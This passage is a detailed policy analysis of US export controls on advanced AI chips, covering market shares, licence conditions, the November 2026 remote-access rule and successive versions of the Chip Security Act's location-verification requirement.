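Nvidia's lead may shrink. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest found that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. One AI developer told the bank that getting models to run on AMD's GPUs now takes three days, compared with six to 12 months a year earlier, because AI models do much of the engineering. That is a single developer's experience, and Anna Wu of Floodlines Research still considers moving away from Nvidia slow and costly. But if switching is becoming this easy, Nvidia has more to lose by going first than it had a year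 ago, and the game of equals will describe the market better.

### Huawei as the rival that no mandate binds

A mandate on American vendors isn't uniform if customers can buy from Huawei instead, because Congress can't make Huawei build a location check. In the game, if every American vendor builds the check and each loses h to Huawei, each gets 2 − h. The vendors are then better off than before only if h is less than 2.

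Nvidia has lost much of its share of the Chinese market, but little of that loss belongs in h, because no law required location checks while it was happening. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share fell from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and would fall to 8% in 2026. The Chinese outlet Guancha gave 2025 shares of 55% for Nvidia and 20% for Huawei, so estimates of the speed of the decline differ. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to take nearly 90% of the market in 2026.

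The main concern with a mandate is that buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would choose Huawei because of the location check. There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's Ascend AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Huawei also can't easily spare chips for export while it is trying to replace Nvidia in China. Its 3.2% share is higher than the 1 to 2% implied by the production estimates in the previous section, but at either share it is too small to absorb many of Nvidia's customers.

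US rules do reach some of Huawei's potential customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules and advised companies to confirm that their supplier had the necessary authorisations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance has not deterred Chinese companies, but it might deter a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur that also needs Nvidia chips and a licence to get them.

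The objection gets stronger with time. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026, and the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that world shipments will rise by 64.6% in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, 2026). If Huawei grew by 83% in 2027 and the world total by 64.6%, Huawei's share would only rise from 3.2% to about 3.6%. This estimate is very rough because it mixes chip counts with computing power. Vendors that added a location check by firmware next year would face almost no competition from Huawei outside China. An operating licence that needs new silicon might not arrive until around 2030, and nobody can say with much confidence what Huawei will be able to export by then.

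### How far US rules reach foreign chips

The US can regulate other foreign designers more easily than Huawei, because most of them rely on American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, as BIS describes it, a product made abroad can fall under US export rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It can also fall under them if the plant that made it, or essential equipment in that plant, is the direct product of such technology or software. Even testing equipment can count as essential.

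The rule gives BIS authority over a chip, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, destination and user. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world, before BIS issued a new rule on 16 November 2026. That rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In an August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, the regulations apply the foreign direct product provision for advanced chips to listed country groups and to certain companies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the version BIS kept in November as worldwide.

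FuriosaAI is a South Korean start-up that designs AI chips. If a foundry makes one of its chips with American equipment, and the chip is fast enough, FuriosaAI could need a BIS licence to sell it in Malaysia, just as Nvidia would. BIS could then make a location check a condition of the licence. FuriosaAI normally needs no licence to sell the same chip to an ordinary customer in South Korea, so BIS could not impose the condition that way.

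BIS can also act through the foundries. In January 2025 it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which required foundries and chip packagers to do more to check whose chips they were making. The rules presume that certain chips made with advanced processes are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption for designers based in China, a number of other countries and the five newly controlled ones. The National Law Review also reports that certain advanced chips now need a licence wherever they are sent if they are made for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

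BIS could in principle make governance features a condition of approval, so that a designer who refused would have trouble getting its chips made, but it has not done so. Such a condition would apply much more uniformly than a requirement on American exporters, and foreign governments would probably resent it more. It would also give them a reason to support foundries that use no American equipment, though building them would take years.

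### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Chips designed by Google and Amazon provide 30% of the computing power in the table above, but the two-vendor game doesn't describe them well. Google designs the overall architecture of its tensor processing units (TPUs), while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google, as Epoch AI describes. When the chips go straight into Google's data centres, foreign buyers can't reject them and resellers can't smuggle them. D is therefore close to zero for Google, but G is too, because Google doesn't need the feature to make a sale.

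A licence privilege is therefore worth little to such a company. The November rule also gives it an easier route, since a company with an American parent can put restricted chips in the five newly controlled countries without a licence if it sends BIS a monthly report. The report must list the parties, the destination, the type and quantity of chips, and their computing power, but BIS would have to verify this information by some other means.

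A uniform mandate can cover every designer's chips if it applies to all chips above a performance threshold. A mandate that applies only to exports would miss chips in American data centres, which would be a large gap for a treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most of any company, much of it in chips it had designed.

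Chips that a company designs for its own use would also be harder for a treaty verifier to check. When Microsoft runs Nvidia chips, an inspector can compare Microsoft's account of them with Nvidia's attestation. But Google designs the attestation for its own TPUs, so the inspector couldn't treat it as an independent check on Google. The verifier would need someone independent to vouch for the design, and could ask TSMC how many of the chips it made.

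This separation between sellers and cloud companies is breaking down. Amazon and Google now sell their chips to other companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that its chip operation would make more than $25bn a year as a separate business. DIGITIMES forecasts that orders from Anthropic, Meta and others will raise Google's TPU shipments to more than eight million in 2027. It expects Nvidia to have about 8.6 million accelerators, or 33.1% of a total of 26 million. Unit counts overstate the position of companies that design smaller chips, but on this forecast Google would nearly match Nvidia in units.

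Once Google sells TPUs to other companies, it faces the same choice as Nvidia: whether to build a location check for its chips. The buyers named so far are American. A foreign company that rents TPUs in Google's cloud already trusts Google with far more than a chip's location, so it is unlikely to be renting them to avoid Nvidia's location check.

### Common technical standards

Vendors can also move together by agreeing on a technical standard. A voluntary standard can help when a privilege is worth between 1 and 3, because each vendor will then build if it expects the other to. Publicly working on a shared design is a good way to create that expectation. A voluntary standard does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, since each vendor would still gain by letting its rival adopt the standard alone.

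Several organisations write standards that matter here:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes computer security standards for federal agencies. Its FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for hardware and software that hold cryptographic keys.
- The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most modern PCs. A TPM stores keys and can sign a record of the software that the computer loaded.
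- The Open Compute Project, which Facebook started in 2011, publishes designs for data-centre hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia used it to launch Caliptra, an open design for the block of circuitry that holds a chip's identity and checks its firmware.
- DMTF, another industry body, writes SPDM, a format that a component can use to send certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia's GPU attestation uses it.

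So rivals have already agreed on much of what attestation needs. They had a commercial reason, because cloud companies want to know that their own servers are genuine and run the right firmware. These standards cover a chip's identity and firmware, but somebody would still have to write the rules for checking its location, including where to put landmark servers, what signal speed to assume and how small the circle of possible locations must be for a chip to pass.

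A voluntary standard usually becomes mandatory because a powerful organisation starts to require it. Federal agencies must use cryptographic products that have passed NIST's validation programme, so vendors who want federal customers pay laboratories to test their products. Private companies can do the same. The Trusted Computing Group published TPM 2.0 in 2014, and Microsoft made it a requirement for Windows 11 in 2021. BIS could also make a standard mandatory for chips sold to certain countries by naming it in its licence conditions.

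This process is slow. Microsoft's requirement came seven years after the specification. NIST issued FIPS 140-2 in 2001, approved its successor only in 2019, and planned to keep the old certificates active until September 2026. An AI chip standard that needed new circuitry would add two or three years for changing the chip's architecture. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that the long lead times are a reason to do the technical research before governments know exactly what they want. A standard for the firmware version of a location check could be quicker, since vendors could update chips they have already sold.

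### The case against uniformity

Requiring every vendor to do the same thing at the same time risks settling on a design too early. Location verification is still immature, and engineers haven't settled which signal speed a ping check should assume. If Congress or BIS mandated one method now, vendors would have little reason to look for a better one, and changing the rule would take another round of legislation or rule-making.

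Chipmakers that share a design also share its flaws. A flaw in Nvidia's own attestation would affect 62.5% of the computing power shipped in the second quarter of 2026, while a flaw in a design that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all used would affect 96.6%. Shared flaws have affected security hardware before. In 2017 researchers showed that a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys. The library was in TPMs that many computer makers had installed and in hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards, and laboratories had certified products that contained it. More people examine a shared open design, so they may find its flaws sooner. But a flaw that works on nearly every American chip would be worth a great deal of effort to an adversary with a state's resources.

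Uniform rules also cost small vendors more relative to their sales. Nvidia ships about 15 times as much computing power as AMD, so a fixed engineering cost is about 15 times higher for AMD per unit of computing power sold. It would be higher still for a start-up. An open design that anyone can use, such as Caliptra, would reduce this cost.

A government could avoid some of these problems by requiring a result, such as showing which country each chip is in, and letting vendors choose the method. But if Nvidia located its chips by timing signals and AMD used inspections, a customer who didn't want American software running in its data centre could still switch to AMD. Vendors would then have a reason to choose whichever permitted method their customers minded least, and that could easily be the one that catches the fewest smugglers. The government would therefore have to set a minimum standard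 of evidence that sworn declarations alone would not meet.

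## Export licences that require location checks

BIS can attach terms to export licences, so it could require location checks without new legislation. It can also set terms for the company that will run the chips, which would stop operators from leaving a vendor's software uninstalled.

### From application to follow-up checks

1. The exporter applies to BIS online, naming the chip, the quantity, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use.
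2. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Its rules set a starting point for each kind of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement. Departments that disagree can take the dispute to a committee and eventually to the president.
3. If the answer is yes, BIS can add conditions, such as a limit on quantity, a ban on resale or a duty to report.
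4. The exporter ships up to the permitted quantity, usually within four years, and keeps records.
5. BIS may check afterwards that the chips are where they should be, typically by sending an official to the site.

Reviewers depend heavily on what applicants tell them. Nvidia's applications to sell chips to China named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls fake. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both companies' addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

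A location check would be added as a licence condition in step 3 and take effect in step 5. The operator might have to connect each chip within a month of delivery and keep it answering pings after that. If chips stopped answering, BIS could send an inspector, refuse further licences or put the operator on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence for US goods and seldom get one. These measures don't recover the chips, and the threat of them deters a cloud company that wants to buy more chips next year but hardly deters a shell company that planned to disappear after one delivery. BIS could reduce this problem by splitting a large order into batches and releasing each one only after the chips in the previous batch had answered.

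### A condition or a privilege

BIS can make a feature a condition of getting a licence, or it can offer privileges, such as faster approval, a larger quota or an exemption from licensing, to exporters whose chips have it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor has $10bn of possible sales a year to countries where exports need a licence, and a 70% margin, so $7bn is at stake. Under a condition, BIS approves 80% of sales of chips with a location check and none without. The gain from building the check, G in the earlier inequality, is 80% of $7bn, or $5.6bn. Under a privilege, BIS approves 80% of sales with the check and 60% without it, so G is 20% of $7bn, or $1.4bn. Both are far more than the $100m that the feature cost to develop in the earlier example.

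But if BIS would approve 79% of sales without the check, the privilege is worth only $70m and the vendor would not add the check to get it. Making the check a condition of the licence works only if BIS is willing to refuse a sale that the White House may want, because a vendor that expects the condition to be waived has no reason to meet it.

A chipmaker gains less from faster licensing alone than from access to a market. Nvidia says that review and licensing of its recent sales to China took more than half a year. At a 10% annual discount rate, a six-month delay to a $1bn order with $700m of margin costs the chipmaker about $33m. The delay costs much more if the customer buys something else instead.

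### What the diffusion rule offered

The most ambitious attempt to offer a privilege was the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept the existing barriers against countries under a US arms embargo, and gave most other countries a quota. The standard quota was about 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, according to the White House's summary. A data-centre company with National Validated End User status could buy up to 320,000 over two years.

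Such a company had to be able to prove that its chips had stayed in the approved country, and it had to meet security standards for its buildings, networks, staff and suppliers. The quota and the company's allowance differed by 270,000 chips. At the prices in the earlier example, those chips are worth $4.7bn of margin to the vendor, unless it could have sold them elsewhere.

Operators had to prove where their chips were, so the rule put no direct duty on Nvidia or AMD to build anything. It would have influenced them through their customers, since operators would prefer a chip that could answer a signed ping over one that needed regular inspections, and would tell their suppliers so. This might have been a good way to get the feature switched on as well as built.

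Industry and several US allies protested against the rule, and in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies then could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, 22 months after publication. The rule's failure is weak evidence of whether operators would have accepted location checks, because the protests were mostly about quotas on friendly countries.

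BIS had also run a simpler scheme since autumn 2024, under which a data centre that passed a security review could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The same November rule abolished it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. BIS now uses preapproval only for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, which need a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a list of preapproved companies.

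### From the AI Action Plan to the H200

The Trump administration has supported location verification in principle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices, working with industry, "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation included no deadline, no reward for vendors that took part and no penalty for those that didn't.

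When the administration then negotiated terms for selling chips to China, it asked for other things, including 15% of the revenue from the H20. The legal basis for this was weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licence applications.

The H200 is much more powerful. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

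BIS followed in January 2026 with a policy that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. An exporter had to show that its sales to China would not leave American customers short of chips, and it could send China no more than half the computing power it sold in the United States of the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The Chinese buyer had to have security procedures and check its own customers.

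The testing requirement also solved the legal problem with the payment. The chips come from Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory means importing them, and the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

None of these terms required the chip to report its location. A country-level check would not have helped much, because the chips were supposed to be in China. Signal delay can show that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of Shanghai, but it can't distinguish Tencent's data centre from a military laboratory in the same city. For licensed sales to China, officials would need attestation of each chip's identity and inspections of the site named in the licence, and the Chinese government would have to let the inspectors in.

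### What a licence to sell in China was worth

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records for these sales. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
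|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tencent's total is 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD. The 75,000 figure also appears for ByteDance and the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS was probably capping how many chips each buyer could get from each vendor, and it could raise such a cap for chips with a governance feature.

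At $25,000 each, the 879,868 licensed chips would bring in $22bn. After manufacturing costs and a 25% payment to the government, Nvidia and AMD would keep about $9.9bn between them. But none of the chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The Chinese government's discouragement of American chips is one likely reason. Other possible reasons are that some of the approvals may have been only weeks old in May, that the American conditions were burdensome, and that Nvidia could sell most of what it made to other customers. Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests that it shipped some after May, but Reuters could not establish how many, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

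The H20, which has no location feature, gives cleaner evidence because its licences came earlier and Nvidia published its sales. Nvidia sold $4.6bn of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, mostly before the licence requirement took effect. In the quarter that ended in October, after it had received licences, it sold about $50m, or roughly 1% of the earlier level. Its finance chief said large orders never arrived because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

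A licence is therefore worth the margin on the permitted sales multiplied by q, the share of those sales that the buyer's government allows. The H200 licences were worth q × $9.9bn. If BIS had made a location check a condition, and Nvidia and AMD had each spent $100m on it, the two companies together would have broken even at a q of about 2%. For the H20, q was below that level. A location check would probably have reduced q further, because the Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over the idea.

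So a licence to sell in China is a poor lever for location checks at present. The Chinese government can close its market to chips the US has licensed, and location checks give it another reason to do so. This could change if Chinese companies needed computing power so badly that their government relented, as it did in 2026 when it let a few of them buy the H200.

### South-East Asia and the November 2026 rule

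The lever looks much stronger in Brazil and the four Asian countries that BIS's November interim rule brought under licensing. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If that is right, some sales there have stopped until licences arrive, and a vendor would value anything that restored those sales.

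Country-level location checks also fit the problem in these places, which is whether a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, is still there. The buyers' governments have also been more receptive than China's. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) mentions that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, and said in November that data centres would have to report their GPU imports and power use. A government that wants this information itself is unlikely to refuse a chip because it can confirm its location, although it might object if only Washington received the results.

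According to its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) relies on licences, customer checks and reports. The summary does not mention location verification, but the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still add a location check to the final version.

The rest of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A licence is now required to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies from China, or from other arms-embargoed countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 has about 16,000 of these units, so the threshold is about 750 chips. A Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without triggering this requirement, but renting out 800 would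 trigger it.

Several provisions stop companies from getting round this easily:

- Separate sites that pool their computing power count as one data centre.
- The duty continues after delivery. An operator that starts renting above the threshold later needs a licence for chips it already has, even if it did not import them.
- Operators that already rented above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence.
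- If a data centre won't tell the exporter enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

An exception for systems that only recommend products or content covers much of what Chinese online retailers do. BIS also claims that some of these rentals had been illegal since October 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

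Location checks do not help with rented computing power. A usage meter could show how much each customer used, but not that a customer in Singapore belongs to a company in Beijing. Operators would have to check ownership records for that.

The presumption about knowledge does give vendors a new reason to want information from their customers. Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement for overseas neoclouds two weeks after BIS released the rule. Customers can use the results in Commerce Department audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, a small part of Nvidia's sales. The announcement can't be credited to the rule alone, because it came the day before Nvidia's chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggling.

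BIS could now make Nvidia's policy a licence condition with almost no engineering work for Nvidia. The condition would also reduce the risk of moving first, because AMD would have to offer something equivalent to sell in the same five countries.

### Exemptions for trusted American companies

Two bills would have given licence exemptions to companies. One was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025. It would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres in many other countries without a licence. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

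Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review large chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. It has a similar exemption, which would require companies to meet security standards, limit ownership by investors from countries of concern and accept audits. Lawmakers revised the bill in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. As of 1 December, the bill's supporters were trying to get parts of it into this year's defence bill.

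The November rule already comes close to this by exempting companies with an American parent. Those companies get no similar exemption for rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the data-centre rule has no exception for sites that American companies run.

These exemptions depend on who owns the data centre, not on what the chip can do, and they weaken a chipmaker's incentive to build governance features. If exempt companies bought 70% of the $10bn of licensed sales in the example above, BIS could attach a location condition to only the remaining $3bn, and G would fall from $5.6bn to about $1.7bn. That would still pay for a firmware feature, but it might not pay for an operating licence or a tamper-resistant meter, which could delay a product.

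Congress or BIS could require companies to provide location evidence to qualify as trusted. The large cloud companies would probably not mind much, since Alphabet reportedly tracks its own chips already. The requirement would give them a reason to demand location features from Nvidia and AMD, as the diffusion rule would have done for operators. The argument against the requirement is that these companies are the least likely to smuggle chips, and each extra duty slows exports that the US government wants to encourage.

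### Staff, changing policy and chips sold at home

BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year and has few inspectors abroad. Location checks should help, because a server can test chips every day, which inspectors can't do. The checks would also produce false alarms. If more than half of compliant chips failed, as IAPS feared for the strictest version of the check, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce over 50,000 failures. But chips in the same building share a connection, so they would mostly fail together. If the fleet were spread evenly over 100 sites, BIS would have perhaps 50 sites to look into, and it could clear many of them by adding a landmark server nearby.

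Staff shortages do not explain every failure, and better information about where chips are is of limited use if the officials who receive it are reluctant to act. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company that prosecutors are now examining, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had become public. The agency's announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own rule.

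Frequent policy changes are a more serious objection. The US government abandoned the diffusion rule within months of publishing it, and a single administration blocked H20 exports and then allowed them again. A vendor can add a location check through firmware in perhaps six months and could recover the cost before the next change. It would be unwise to start a three-year hardware project because of a licence term. Licences are therefore a reasonable way to get location checks and attestation on chips that already have the keys, but a bad way to get features that need new silicon.

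A law would last longer, which is one argument for the Chip Security Act. It would also settle some doubts about BIS's powers. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which never passed. A condition on location should be safer from challenge, because it concerns a physical product that BIS has licensed for export.

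Licence terms bind only people who apply for licences. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160m of H100 and H200 chips from the United States, some of them falsely labelled. The network never applied for a licence, so no licence condition could have bound it. A location check would have caught those chips only if chips sold to American customers already ran one, and BIS has no licence for those sales in which to require it.

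## A legal requirement on all exported chips: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism, such as a location check, on every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States. The requirement would apply even to sales that need no licence, so a vendor could not avoid it by selling only to countries exempt from licensing.

On 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. According to Eastland, this was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for half a century.

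Leaders expected to publish the text within days. Eastland's anonymous sources said the bill had changed little, but her article does not identify the version leaders started from. The versions differ on some important points, including whether chipmakers must report a failed check.

### From a bill to the defence package

In May 2025, Illinois congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for stopping chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking. Senator Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May, according to the official text, though some accounts give 9 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced an almost identical House bill the same month, with Foster among seven cosponsors.

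That August, Huizenga drafted an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but the bill did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The committee adopted a substitute, a new text that replaces the whole bill, and advanced it by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead. Neither account mentions opposition.

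In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to this year's defence bill. Political conditions improved sharply in November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and soon afterwards Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under criminal investigation. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, promised to work hard to get the chip measures into the final package, the Hindustan Times reported.

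Such measures often disappear at this last stage, when negotiators reconcile the House and Senate versions and the White House lobbies for changes. In 2025, Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed at this stage with White House support. This year the Chip Security Act got through, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

### How the versions differ

The table compares the *Chip Security Act* of May 2025 with a marked-up draft of 15 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) and Huizenga's June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The details of the committee's substitute come from clauses quoted in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman is a critic who wants the bill to be stricter and claims no legal expertise.

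| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Show whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations |
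| Methods named | None | Site audits, company certifications, pings, others | Site audits, pings, others | Site audits, company certifications, pings, others |
| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and signs of tampering | The same as March, but only if Commerce decides to require it |
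| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The May version required Commerce to make sure that chips were "outfitted with" security mechanisms, and the July draft changed this to "secured by". The change matters a great deal to chipmakers because the new wording covers measures that add nothing to the chip, such as an auditor counting chips in a data centre. The May definition already allowed a "physical security mechanism", but it gave no examples, so a chipmaker would probably have planned for software.

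The aim also narrowed between July 2025 and March 2026. The mechanism now only has to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, rather than where it is. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would not count unless Commerce listed Thailand. The narrower aim suits ping-based checks, which are better at ruling out a distant country than at identifying a building. The requirement is much less clear for an H200 that a Chinese company bought legally and then passed to a military laboratory, because the chip was already in a destination of concern.

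All versions cover chips and computers in the main export classes for AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, and products in neighbouring classes that reach the same performance. The July draft let Commerce limit the requirement to hardware marketed for AI data centres. The June amendment requires Commerce to apply a similar limit, so gaming cards would be exempt even if they were fast enough to fall into the export classes. The amendment also exempts ordinary central processors and network switches.

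### Who has to do what

The bill requires Commerce to write rules but is vague about who must obey them. A covered chip must have a security mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, which could mean Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. The June amendment requires Commerce to ask the public to help clarify which companies must comply. Foundries such as TSMC are exempt unless they also design the chips.

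Even if Commerce put the duty on server makers, they might still ask Nvidia to add a signed reply to its firmware, because Super Micro and Dell could not add one themselves. But they could instead arrange inspections without Nvidia's help, which would leave Nvidia with nothing to build.

Suppose the June amendment became law on 20 December 2026. Commerce would then face these deadlines:

- **18 July 2027:** report to Congress on which mechanisms would work, what they would cost and which ones it plans to require.
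- **16 September 2027:** publish a proposed rule.
- **20 December 2027:** issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism for exports.
- **20 December 2028:** report on whether the mechanisms need strengthening, and repeat the exercise each year until 2031.
- **20 December 2030:** the last date for requiring improvements from the first of those assessments, if Commerce finished it on time.

Rehman objects that these periods are much too long and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines. Commerce must carry out the assessments, but it only "may" require stronger mechanisms afterward. A chipmaker would have enough time to build new circuitry by 2030 but little reason to start before Commerce decided. The amendment therefore gives vendors a fairly strong reason to prepare a firmware check in 2027 but only a weak reason to design tamper-resistant hardware.

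Commerce could also keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and user. Under the May 2025 bill, only licence holders had to supply this information. The June amendment lets Commerce demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory because it could help verify compliance with a treaty. The register would help only partly, because the amendment doesn't apply to chips in the United States.

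### How the reporting duty changes what a vendor wants to know

The May 2025 bill required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company with a good location check would often obtain such information and have to report its own customers, while a company with no check seldom would. On its own, this duty gives a chipmaker a reason not to find out where its chips are.

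The March substitute reversed that incentive. It required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stops responding would therefore trigger a report, so a vendor that wants to avoid reports needs a mechanism that works. The requirement would be burdensome if many chips that had not been diverted failed the check, as IAPS feared for the strictest form of ping check. A vendor would then want to add landmark servers or loosen its assumptions about signal speed, though looser assumptions make the check easier to fool.

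The June amendment kept this wording but made the reports optional for Commerce. If the final law follows the amendment, vendors won't know until the 2027 rule whether a failed check has any consequences. That is probably the most important difference between the two texts for chipmakers' incentives.

### Exclusions, waivers and costs

Under similar clauses in the June and July texts, Commerce need not require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. These clauses don't forbid such features, and the June amendment leaves BIS's other enforcement powers unchanged.

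The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work, and to mandate any it found appropriate. The June amendment mentions neither, but it would still require Commerce to examine "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use. A suspicious customer could reasonably see that as a way for both ideas to return.

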